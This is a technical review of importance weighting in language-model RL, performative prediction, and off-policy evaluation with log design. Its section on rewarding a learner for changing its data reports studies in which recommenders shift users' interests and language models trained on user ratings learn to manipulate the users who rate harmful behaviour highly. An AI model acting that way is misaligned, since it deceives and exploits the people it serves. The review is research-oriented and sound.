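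Ye and colleagues try to keep the ratios from becoming so extreme. They add random noise to the inputs of every layer when computing the current model's probabilities, and learn the amount of noise during training. The noise is meant to make the model react less sharply to small differences in rounding or parameters. With noise and token weights, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 37.9% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for the best method without noise. A 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python code over several turns did best with noise and answer weights, scoring 50.5%, compared with 48.7% for the best method without noise.

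Ye and colleagues suggest that token weights work better in short tasks because their bias is small there, while with answer weights a single extreme token can cause clipping to discard a whole answer. In longer tasks, they suggest, the token bias grows, so answer weights do better. This is plausible, but among their own masking baselines without noise, token weights beat answer weights in both short and longer tasks, by 48.7% to 46.9% in the longer ones.

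Li, Li and colleagues instead use a random test to decide which old tokens to treat as new. A token passes with probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio of any token at that point. Tokens that pass get a weight of 1, and the rest keep their ratio as their weight.

This leaves the token-weighted update unchanged on average only for the accepted tokens, not overall as the paper states. Suppose the old model chose between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Their ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so the test always accepts the first token and accepts the second a quarter of the time. The accepted tokens are 80% first and 20% second, matching the current model. But the rejected tokens are all second tokens. Including them with a weight of 0.4 gives totals of 0.5 and 0.275, so the first token's share is 65%, whereas ordinary token weights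 would give exactly 80%.

The test is therefore a compromise between weighting and not weighting, and it seems useful. It raised GRPO's average score on four maths benchmarks from 49.1% to 52.6% with Qwen3-8B and from 51.3% to 57.7% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Gains on search tasks were smaller, between 0.6 and 3.1 points across the algorithms and models tested. When Li, Li and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch from 4 to 8 and 16, accuracy fell with and without the test, but remained higher with it.

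### Rounding error and policy lag

Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two sources of mismatch by computing one extra probability, the trainer's own calculation with the sampler's old parameters. If q is the sampler's recorded probability, then

log(p_new/q) = log(p_new/p_old) + log(p_old/q).

The first term on the right is the *policy lag*, which comes from changes in the parameters, and the second is the *numerical discrepancy*, which comes from the engine.

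In one experiment, small Qwen3 models were trained for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. When the sampler stored numbers with only 8 bits, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token on a log scale, or about 2%, throughout training. When the sampler kept its initial parameters, the lag grew a hundredfold. Policy lag can reinforce itself because it biases the update, and the biased update moves the model further from the sampler.

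The two sources of mismatch also need different corrections. When the sampler matches the model being trained, the effects of all possible next tokens on the update cancel if the tokens have the same advantage. A mismatch leaves a remainder, which *score centring* subtracts. With score centring, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 46.5% accuracy when trained on samples from the 8-bit sampler, the same as with fresh samples, but only 12.2% with the stale sampler. Truncated token weights did better on the stale data, reaching 20.9%, but failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11 and the model began to diverge from those trained on fresh samples.

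Li, Zhou and Lan therefore combine the corrections. Their method centres the numerical part, clips the lag part and copies the current parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half. Accuracy after 40 steps with a stale sampler was:

| Method | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 8 billion (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2% | 33.4% | 35.4% |
| Score centring | 12.2% | 15.9% | 51.4% |
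| Truncated token weights | 20.9% | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Combined method | 31.7% | 51.9% | 49.6% |
| Fresh samples | 46.5% | 57.6% | 55.3% |

When the parameters were not copied, two of the three runs of the combined method on the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended below their starting accuracy. The usual measure of divergence did not detect these collapses because it used only text that the old sampler had written. The trained model had moved towards tokens to which the old sampler gave a probability below 0.001, which is a practical failure of overlap.

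The combined method is also slow. It took 113 seconds per step on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, while training on fresh samples took 50 seconds and was more accurate. About 19 of the 113 seconds went to an unnecessary calculation, but the method would still be slower without it. Generating answers took only 6.5 seconds per step with fresh samples, so using old ones could save little time. The case for asynchronous training is stronger when answers are long and generation takes up most of the training time.

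### Why the experiments disagree

How stale a sampler's answers are depends on the size of the updates since it last changed, as well as their number. Song and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates between parameter copies to the sampler. They used ordinary GRPO on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Training stayed stable when the product of the learning rate and the copying interval was below a roughly constant limit. Copying every 64 updates instead of every 16 therefore cuts the highest stable learning rate to about a quarter. Among runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so a long period of improvement doesn't prove that a setting is stable.

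This may explain why truncated token weights failed after 11 steps for Li, Zhou and Lan but remained stable for 100 updates in *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026), where the sampler changed only every 96 updates. Pan used a different optimiser and penalised movement away from the initial model, so the two models may have moved very different distances per update. The models and tasks also differed.

Mistakes in the test code can also change which method appears best. Pan first found that a new method outperformed both PPO clipping and truncated weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the supposed PPO ratio compared the trainer with itself, so it was always 1 and clipping never took effect. A script also failed to pass the intended random seeds to the runs with truncated weights. In a second, smaller training system, a queue supplied the same 48 answers for the first 33 updates.

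After Pan corrected these errors, truncated weights matched the new method in the main system, with accuracies of 76% to 79% when the sampler changed every 96 updates. Training without correction for the old samples ended with accuracies of 10% to 28%. In the smaller system, training with truncated weights no longer collapsed, though the new method still led by 7 to 10 points.

The choice of denominator also affects Li, Zhou and Lan's results for PPO, which scored 0% with a stale sampler on their smallest model. Their version measured each change from the trainer's parameters at the start of the batch, so its clip couldn't limit the lag that had already built up. They report that PPO tolerated stale samples in earlier work by Marek and Ryabinin, and attribute the difference to the choice of denominator.

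Ratios multiply in the same way for models of any size, but the rankings of methods are much less certain to carry over. Truncated weights performed very badly at 1.7 billion parameters but slightly better than the combined method at 8 billion, although the comparison at 8 billion used only one run of each method. The largest model in any of these experiments has 30 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are maths problems whose answers a program can check. A developer training a larger model on long tasks with tools would need to repeat the comparison, and should track both the effective sample size and the accuracy of answers written by the current model.

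## When a deployed system changes the data it is next trained on

Organisations usually retrain a decision system on records collected while it was in use, so the system's own decisions have shaped those records. Suppose the clinic lets a program trained on the file without severity decide whom to treat. The program estimates a recovery rate of 54% with treatment and 74% without, so the clinic stops treating patients. The recovery rate falls from 64% to 50%, although treating everyone would have raised it to 70%.

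The next file contains 1,000 untreated patients, of whom 500 recovered. Retraining on this file alone will lower the program's forecast for untreated patients to 50%, but the file has no treated patients to compare them with, so it provides no basis for changing the policy. This problem, in which a mistaken policy prevents the collection of data that would correct it, is known as *lock-in*.

Keeping the old records can end the lock-in, but only if the recovery rates happen to allow it. If the program pools all its records, the recovery rate among untreated patients is 58% after one round, 55% after two and 53% after three, which is below the 54% for treated patients, so the program starts treating again. But if treatment had raised severe patients' chance of recovery only to 0.4, treated patients in the original file would have recovered 45% of the time. The pooled rate for untreated patients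 can't fall below 50%, so the program would never treat anyone again, even though treating everyone would have a value of 0.65.

An analyst can learn more from the two files than the program does. If the mix of patients hasn't changed, the new file gives the value of treating no one, 0.50. If the doctors used to treat the sicker patients, the earlier argument about hidden causes puts the value of treating everyone between 0.54 and 0.77. Treatment therefore adds between 0.04 and 0.27. The clinic loses this evidence if it deletes its old logs after retraining.

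### Missing actions, missing outcomes and changed behaviour

At the clinic, an action disappeared from the records. Similarly, the model at Mercari, the online marketplace discussed earlier, never recommended coupons for the bottom 20% of new customers. Retraining on those records couldn't show whether coupons work for customers far below the cut-off.

A deployed system can also prevent some outcomes from being observed. The clinic still learns how its untreated patients fare, so it can notice that 50% recover instead of the predicted 74%. A bank can't check its predictions about rejected applicants this way, because it never sees whether they would have repaid. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 published works, describes how lending data can come to include only approved loans.

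Suppose a bank needs 85% of borrowers in a group to repay, and it starts with 20 loans to each of many groups whose true repayment rate is 90%. In about 13% of these groups, 16 or fewer of the 20 borrowers will repay. The bank stops lending to those groups and never learns that they were profitable. If it had overestimated a group's repayment rate instead, it would have kept lending, and the further loans would have exposed the error. The same asymmetry biases sample averages in adaptive experiments.

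People may also respond to the system, in which case even complete records can mislead. Suppose 10% of a group would default at a low interest rate and 20% at a high one. If a bank predicts 20% and charges the high rate, 20% default and the new data match its prediction. The data would also match if the bank had predicted 10% and charged the low rate.

Other predictions become false when people act on them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a real model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because they had received more aggressive care. If hospitals had used the prediction to justify giving them less care, their risk would have risen.

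### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the data it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, this is the distribution under do(θ). With ℓ(z; θ) as the model's loss on a data point z, they define two kinds of solution:

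- A *stable* model θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ_S). It is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.
- An *optimal* model θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ). It has the lowest loss after the data have responded.

Both of the bank's forecasts are stable, although one of them makes twice as many borrowers default.

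Suppose a shop gives a product θ units of shelf space and earns z per unit of space. The space costs θ²/2, so the shop's loss is θ²/2 − θz. Displaying the product also makes it better known, so z has a mean of 1 + 0.25θ.

When the shop retrains, it treats the latest mean of z as fixed, and the best θ is then equal to that mean. Starting from θ = 0, it chooses 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, and approaches the stable point, 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33. To find the optimum, it has to include the response in the loss:

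θ²/2 − θ(1 + 0.25θ) = θ²/4 − θ.

This is lowest at θ = 2, where the loss is −1, compared with −0.89 at the stable point. Retraining doesn't find the optimum because it ignores the extra demand that shelf space creates. If the shop started at 2 and kept retraining, it would cut back to 1.5, then 1.375, and approach 1.33 again.

An optimal model isn't always a desirable one. In a coin-toss example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature x is 1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θx, and the true probability is 0.5 + μx + εθx. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2 and x = 1, the stable model predicts 75%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the true probability is then 77%. The optimal model still has a lower squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated forecast makes the outcome less uncertain.

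Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that optimal models are harder to verify than stable ones. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal, she has to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

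- The loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards in θ by at least some amount γ.
- The loss is *smooth*, meaning that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- The data respond weakly. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′, and ε < γ/β. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.)

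Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the shop, γ and β are 1, and ε is 0.25 if shelf space changes only the mean of z, so each round removes at least three quarters of the remaining error. If the mean of z were 1 + 1.5θ, retraining from θ = 0 would produce 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. With a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can jump back and forth forever even if the data respond very weakly to the model.

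Cut-offs also break the third condition. Suppose everyone in a group will fall ill without treatment, treatment prevents the illness, and doctors treat the whole group if the predicted risk θ is at least 1/2. A prediction of 1 leads to treatment, so nobody falls ill and the retrained model predicts 0. Treatment then stops, everyone falls ill and the next model predicts 1. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematical example to show that a stable model may not exist. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue that the usual convergence theory is unrealistic because people in medicine and education often act on cut-offs.

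An alternative is to choose at random among several models. In the illness example, the clinic could use a forecast of 0.50 half the time and 0.49 the other half. Half the patients would get treatment and the other half would fall ill. The average squared error would be 0.255, compared with 0.250 for the best single forecast on the same data, 0.50. No model could do much better on these data, so the mixture is approximately stable. Farina and Perdomo prove that for convex losses such a mixture always exists, however the forecasts affect the data, and that the number of deployments needed to find one grows roughly as d log(1/e), for d parameters and a permitted error of e. But stability doesn't make the forecasts useful. In this example, they are no better than a coin toss, and the clinic withholds an effective treatment from half its patients.

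*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. For instance, if the mean of z in the shop were 1 − θ, retraining from θ = 0 on only the latest round would make θ alternate between 0 and 1. If the shop pooled the last two rounds, θ would go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625 and settle at 0.5.

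### When the system has a strong influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model affects the data more than anything else does. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions. Average watch time is αq + βf, where q is the video's quality, f is the prediction, and α and β measure their influence. Retraining with squared error plus a penalty δf² gives

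f_new = (αq + βf_old)/(1 + δ),

which converges if the size of β is less than 1 + δ.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 3. Without a penalty, any error triples with each round. With a penalty of δ = 6, the predictions settle at q/4. Actual watch time is then 1.75q, seven times the prediction, but the predictions still rank the videos by quality. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the ranking even when the model's influence is much stronger than the effect of quality.

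That conclusion depends on promotion affecting all videos equally. Hardt also gives a formula for unequal effects, which can reverse the ranking. For example, two videos might have qualities of 1.0 and 0.8, with α = 1 and no penalty. If β is 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second, the stable predictions are 1.0/0.5 = 2.0 and 0.8/0.3 = 2.67, so the worse video ranks higher. The theory also assumes that every kind of video keeps appearing in the data, which rules out lock-in.

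Hardt applies the same idea to language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. With unlimited data, the new model matches the mixture exactly. If a share λ of the text is generated, each round multiplies the gap between the model and real text by λ. With 10% real text, the gap falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If developers also keep all the text from earlier rounds, the gap shrinks much more slowly, roughly as t^(−0.1) after t rounds, so the number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it.

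If a model generated all the text it is next trained on, the theory predicts no change. A model that wrongly names Maxwell as a paper's author in 60% of its texts will learn to do so 60% of the time. But real training sets are finite, and a phrase that occurs on average once in 10,000 texts will be missing from about 37% of samples of that size. A model trained on a sample without the phrase may stop producing it.

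In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) tested repeated training on logic expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The output remained correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed this decline without stopping it. Hardt's result is therefore best read as describing the average pull of real text, without the losses from sampling. Because any further training changes a model, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares a series of models trained on their own text with another trained on the same amount of new real text. Future experiments should include the same comparison.

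### When the world is changing too

A shop's sales also change with the seasons, and a bank's defaults with the economy. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from a source that the system does not affect but that may change over time. (This α is unrelated to Hardt's.) The factor by which each round of retraining multiplies the error becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ. If 40% of the data come from the outside source, a factor of 1.5, which is too large for retraining to converge, falls to 0.9, and retraining converges. But the stable point keeps moving if the outside source keeps changing.

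The experiment used credit data on 30,000 people and simulated how applicants would alter their records to look more creditworthy. Retraining stayed closer to the stable point when a large share of the data came from a fixed outside source, but a large share from a source that changed at random every round made the results worse. The applicants' responses followed a formula, so the experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't measure how real borrowers behave.

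### Rewarding a learner for changing its data

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting its users better, or by changing who uses the site and what they like so that clicks become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues worry that an algorithm may learn the second way even if its designers intended only the first. Ordinary training often prevents this because it doesn't reward the algorithm for the later effects of its predictions. Their experiments show that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can cause the algorithm to learn the second way.

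In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always adds 0.5 to its current reward, but cooperating adds 1 to its next reward. The designers tell the agent to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect. Simple learning algorithms almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Agents now often cooperated, especially in large populations. Learners that had cooperated earlier had higher rewards when they were compared with the others, so they were more likely to be copied.

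Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The cause is confounding by the agent's previous action, which the agent doesn't observe. That action affects the current reward and usually matches the current action. If the agent repeats its previous action 90% of the time and uses both actions equally often, its average reward is −0.1 after cooperating and −0.4 after defecting. Cooperation therefore looks better, although switching to defection would always raise the current reward.

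Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see tend to leave. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. The simulation produces some change by design, so it can't show how much real recommenders cause.

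As a remedy, they tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in the simple tests but didn't work in the news recommender.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines a related danger in language models trained on simulated user ratings. Its results suggest that even if only a very small share of users rate harmful behaviour highly, training can produce a model that manipulates those users in particular. An average over all users could easily hide this manipulation. The paper acknowledges that its simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. Its results are evidence that models can exploit the people who rate them, which is not quite the same as changing what those people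 want.

### Randomise, hold out or model the response

The clinic could have avoided lock-in by continuing to treat a random 5% of patients. Of 1,000 patients, 50 would be treated and about 35 of them (70%) would recover, compared with 475 of the 950 untreated patients (50%). The difference of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.07, so one round would probably reveal the mistake. If treatment instead lowered the recovery rate by 0.20, about ten fewer patients would recover because of the test. A bank can likewise approve a few of the applicants it would normally reject.

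Randomising individual decisions works less well when people respond to the system as a whole. If borrowers change their behaviour because they know the bank's rule, those it approves at random will have changed theirs too. The bank then needs a *held-out population*, such as a set of towns where it keeps using the old rule. A change in the economy affects both these towns and the ones under the new rule, so the difference between them shows the new rule's effect, if the towns were comparable to begin with and don't influence each other.

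A held-out population can show that a system does harm without showing what to do instead. If half the clinic's 1,000 patients stayed with their doctors, about 64% of that half would recover, compared with 50% of those under the program. The manager would know to switch the program off, but the doctors' records would still make treatment look harmful, so she wouldn't learn that treating everyone is better than either policy. If a system works, holding people out also denies them its benefits.

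Modelling the response requires fewer experiments but more assumptions. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the response if it is linear and constant. The shop's first two changes in θ are 1 and 0.25. Dividing the second by the first gives a response of 0.25, from which the shop can calculate the optimum of 2. But if the basic level of demand rose from 1 to 1.1 between those rounds, the changes would be 1 and 0.35, and the shop would estimate the response as 0.35, which is 40% too high.

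*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and flags predicted changes that differ greatly from those expected under random recommendations. With simulated users, the predictions were almost as good as those made with the true rules of preference change. Real users may respond in ways that past interactions don't reveal, especially to a recommender unlike any they have used.

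Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that needs no model of the response. It changes the system's parameters slightly in a random direction for half the population and in the opposite direction for the other half, then moves towards the version with the lower loss. A chain of shops at the stable point of 1.33 could try 1.23 units of shelf space in half its branches and 1.43 in the rest. Once demand had responded, the average losses would be about −0.85 and −0.92, so the chain would learn to add space, whereas ordinary retraining would leave it at 1.33. The comparison is fair only if advertising the product in one branch doesn't raise demand in another.

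## Checking an estimate and designing better logs

An analyst can check an estimate in seven ways before anyone acts on it. The first three use only the weights, so she can run them before she sees any outcomes and starts to favor a particular answer. The next three require outcomes, and the last requires new patients.

### Checks on the weights

Importance weights should average 1. When the clinic's records are used to evaluate treating everyone, the 50 treated mild patients each have a weight of 10 and the 450 treated severe patients each have a weight of 1.11. These weights add up to 1,000 across 1,000 records, so the average is 1. With this many records, chance alone can move the average by 0.13 either way. A larger gap suggests wrong propensities, lost records or actions that the logging policy never took. At the clinic that treats every severe patient, the weights for treating no one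 average only 0.5, because there are no records of untreated severe patients.

Errors can cancel in the overall average. An analyst who wrongly believes the doctors chose treatments by tossing a coin gives every treated patient a weight of 2, and these weights also average 1. But they average 0.2 among mild patients and 1.8 among severe ones, so she should repeat the check within each severity group. She can't do this if nobody recorded severity. If she estimated the propensities by counting within the same groups, the averages will automatically be 1, so the check is useless.

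The next check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For the policy of treating everyone, it is 1,000²/5,556 = 180, or 18% of the records. This is a rough guide because it ignores outcomes. Judging by the variances calculated earlier, the true figure is about 5% for plain weighting and 26% for self-normalised weighting.

For a target policy that always takes the same action in a given context, the analyst can predict this percentage before collecting any data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) shows that in large samples it approaches 1/E[1/q], where q is the logging policy's probability of the action the target policy would take. For treating everyone in the clinic, that is 1/(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.11) = 0.18. The same log can be good for evaluating one policy and poor for another. If the doctors instead treated 99% of severe patients and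 1% of mild ones, the effective sample would rise from 90% to 99% for treating only severe patients but fall from 18% to 2% for treating everyone.

Li also tested how well a low effective sample size warns of a bad estimate. When importance weighting failed on one log but not on another, the failing log had the lower effective sample size about 85% of the time. However, no single cut-off worked across datasets, and the measure was weak at ranking different policies on the same log, which is the comparison most analysts need. The measure was also misleading when the propensities were poorly modeled, because the failing log then had the lower value only 5% of the time.

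The effective sample size also doesn't account for actions that never occurred. At the clinic that treats every severe patient, a policy of treating no one has an effective sample size of 45%. That looks better than 18%, even though half the patients provide no evidence about what happens without treatment.

The third check is what share of the total comes from the largest weights. The 50 treated mild patients are 5% of the clinic's records but have half the weight and account for 64% of the weighted recoveries. The analyst should check these patients' records individually, because if five of their 45 recoveries were data-entry errors, the estimate would fall from 0.70 to 0.65. She can't check records that would have had large weights but by chance were never collected, and in long sequences these may be most of the records that matter.

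### Checks on the outcomes

The analyst should then compare estimators. If her outcome model gives 0.54 and importance weighting gives 0.70, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because the methods can all be wrong for the same reason. For example, without the severity column, the outcome model, weighting and the doubly robust estimator all give 0.54.

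The analyst should also estimate the value of the logging policy, which she already knows to be 0.64. This can expose coding mistakes, badly joined tables and, in long sequences, accumulated regression errors. Plain weighting passes this check automatically because every weight is 1. The linear regression that put the value of treating everyone at 0.74 also passes, since it gives exactly 0.64 for the doctors' policy. If the policy has changed in the past, she can run a harder test by predicting the recovery rate after the change from only the earlier records, then comparing her prediction with the actual rate.

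The sixth check uses an outcome that the action cannot affect. At the clinic, treatment can't change how a patient arrived. In the file without severity, 74% of treated patients and 26% of untreated ones came by ambulance, so treatment seems to raise ambulance use by 48 percentage points. This impossible effect reveals the confounding, and it falls to zero with correct weights for severity. The check detects only hidden causes that also influence the chosen outcome.

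A small live trial tests all the assumptions together. If the clinic treated 200 new patients, their recovery rate would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to tell 0.70 from 0.54. Telling 0.70 from 0.74 would take more than 500 patients. The same noise makes trials a poor way to rank good estimators, so Li reports comparisons with randomised trials separately from those with exactly known answers. A small trial can also miss rare harms and effects that appear only when everyone is under the new policy.

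### Which estimator wins where

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) tested 33 methods for sequences of decisions on the Caltech suite, a benchmark of eight simulated environments. No method was consistently best. The most successful one, which combines fitted value functions with a doubly robust correction, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the test conditions.

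| Situation | What tended to work best |
|---|---|
| Little data | Fitted value functions |
| Long sequences, very different policies, few distinct states | State-visitation weighting |
| Records that omit part of the state | Combinations of a model and weights |
| Random environments or estimated propensities, with little data | A model alone |
| Weighting without a model | Self-normalised per-decision weights |

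Lengthening the sequences made errors about ten times larger, while a comparable increase in the difference between the two policies made them about a hundred times larger. In Enduro, an Atari game with very long sequences, none of the methods based on a model alone convincingly beat a plain average of the old policy's results.

Simulated logs may be tidier than real ones. The Open Bandit data, released in 2020, gave researchers real logged feedback and standard software implementations of the common estimators. Li checked four estimators against those implementations and got the same results.

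Li's benchmark covers single decisions in which the target policy treats a fixed share of people, those with the highest scores. It compares six estimators on five datasets. The doubly robust estimator was the most stable and performed almost as well with estimated propensities as with true ones. When importance weighting used estimated propensities, its failure rate rose from 6.3% of conditions to between 37% and 63%, depending on the propensity model.

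This seems to conflict with the Caltech finding that combined methods can do worse than a model alone when propensities are estimated. The likely reason is that errors compound when propensities are multiplied across a sequence, while a single decision uses only one propensity. Li's logs were also synthetic and had no propensity below 0.02, so the benchmark doesn't show how the estimators perform with more extreme weights.

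### Why choosing an estimator is hard

In ordinary prediction, an analyst compares models on held-out records. Here the held-out records don't contain the quantity she wants to estimate, the result of a policy that nobody ran. Voloshin and colleagues point out that this leaves no signal for tuning an estimator's settings.

One tempting substitute for sequences is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between a value function's prediction at one step and the reward plus its own prediction at the next. As van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain, the average square of this gap has two parts:

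squared temporal-difference error = squared error of the average prediction + variance of the next-step target.

The variance depends on the candidate value function, so a wrong candidate can score better than the correct one if its targets vary less. If the earlier clinic with two decisions always treats, 60% of patients are mild at step two.

| | Correct candidate | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
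| Value at the start | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Value if mild at step two | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Value if severe at step two | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Squared error at step one | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Squared error at step two | 0.154 | 0.164 |
| Total | 0.192 | 0.174 |

The wrong candidate scores better even with unlimited data. Nobody can know at step one which patients will become mild, and the wrong candidate is penalized less for this uncertainty because its two step-two values are closer together.

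Van der Laan and colleagues propose a tournament instead. To score one candidate against another, the analyst multiplies the first one's temporal-difference error by the difference between their predictions, and averages the products over held-back records. Random errors cancel because she averages before taking the size of the result. In the example, the correct candidate scores 0 and the wrong one scores 0.01. The analyst subtracts a penalty from each score, in case no candidate is exactly right, and picks the candidate whose worst score is lowest.

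In tests on a simulated hopping robot, this method was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method, and on a second benchmark the two performed about equally well. The guarantee is relative to the best available candidate. The tournament still selects a candidate even if all of them are bad or affected by hidden confounding.

Evaluating a policy on the same records used to choose it gives an optimistic estimate, and fitting the outcome model on separate records doesn't fix this. Li found that this precaution made the estimate even more optimistic when the policy had been fitted to all the data. Fitting the policy on separate records as well reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in eight simulated settings, seven of which used the same set of people. But each split produces a slightly different policy, so the result measures how well the learning procedure does, and the final policy fitted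 to all the data may do better or worse.

### What to record

Many of these problems are easier to prevent than to repair. A log should record the propensity, the version of the policy and the context the policy received as input.

Databases often overwrite old values. If the clinic's system updates severity at discharge, treated patients will appear less severely ill than they were when the doctors chose the treatment, and an analyst who adjusts for severity will be adjusting for a result of the treatment. The propensity should be the probability of the action actually taken, accounting for any filter or shortage that overrode the program's first choice.

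The analyst can use the version to identify which code made the decision. Agarwal and colleagues note that an organisation can store the code of its old policies and so calculate the probability of any action in any context. These probabilities help when she pools logs from different versions. Suppose half the mild patients came under a version that treated 10% of them and half under a version that treated 90%. A treated mild patient from the first version would ordinarily have a weight of 10. But a mild patient in the pooled file had a 50% chance of treatment, so the analyst can give every treated mild patient a weight of 2.

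### Trading results for information

Exploration can greatly improve a log. If the clinic treated a random 30% of mild patients instead of 10%, the effective sample size for evaluating a policy of treating everyone would rise from 18% to 45% of the records. With 10,000 records, the standard error of plain weighting would fall from 0.021 to 0.011. About ten more patients in every 1,000 would also recover, because the treatment helps. If the treatment instead lowered mild patients' recovery rate by 0.1, about ten fewer in every 1,000 would recover.

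Learning about the opposite policy, treating no one, would mean more lost recoveries. The effective sample for that policy would still be about 18%, because the doctors leave only one in ten severe patients untreated. Leaving three in ten severe patients untreated would raise it to 42%, but about 30 fewer patients per 1,000 would recover.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* works out how to collect the most useful log for plain importance weighting. When outcomes are yes or no, each action adds to the variance in proportion to

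π(a|x)² r(x, a) / π₀(a|x),

where r is the action's success rate. The logging policy should therefore favour actions that the target policy takes often, which the paper calls coverage, and actions that often succeed, which it calls reward. These aims conflict when the target policy often takes actions that rarely succeed. If the designer knows both the target policy and the success rates, the best choice is to make π₀(a|x) proportional to π(a|x)√r(x, a).

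In the paper's example, users stream one recommendation 90% of the time they see it and another 10% of the time. The target policy shows the popular one 10% of the time, while the best logging policy shows it 25% of the time. Users stream 30% of what they see under the logging policy, compared with 18% under the target policy. The logging policy also gives a more precise estimate than running the target policy would, with a variance per record of 0.112 instead of 0.148.

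A designer who knew the exact success rates could calculate the target policy's value without a log. In practice she has rough estimates, and relying on them too much can produce a worse log than running the target policy would. The paper recommends pulling each estimate towards the average for its context. If the estimates' error variance equals the true variance between actions, she should move each estimate halfway to that average.

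Her best design also depends on what she knows about the target policy. If she knows neither the policy nor the success rates, choosing actions uniformly at random gives the best worst-case precision. If the target policy always takes the same action in a given context, as a policy of treating everyone does, running it gives the most precise estimate. Designing a different log is therefore most useful when the target policy is too risky to run or when she needs one log to evaluate several policies.

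To evaluate several policies, the paper replaces π in its rule with the square root of the average of π². Under this rule, a clinic that gave equal importance to evaluating "treat everyone" and "treat no one" would treat 51% of mild patients and 61% of severe ones. About 62% of patients would recover, compared with 64% under the doctors' policy and 60% with a coin toss.

Organisations that can't use the exact rule can choose with equal probability among the k actions with the highest predicted success. In simulations with 100,000 actions and a target policy that used 200 of them, the best k was 181 with 1,000 records and 249 with 100,000 records. All the evidence for these gains comes from theory and simulation, and the exact rule applies only to plain weighting. With a doubly robust estimator and a good outcome model, the best rule depends on how unpredictable each action's outcome is instead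 of on its success rate, and the clinic should treat 43% of mild patients instead of 51%.

### Logging what could have been shown

Sometimes the question is about a feature of the action, such as whether a chatbot's friendliness keeps people talking. This is hard to answer because each response may be unique, and the system adapts it to traits that nobody recorded. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows that researchers can solve this problem if the log also includes an item that the system could have shown but didn't, and that item's probability relative to that of the item it showed.

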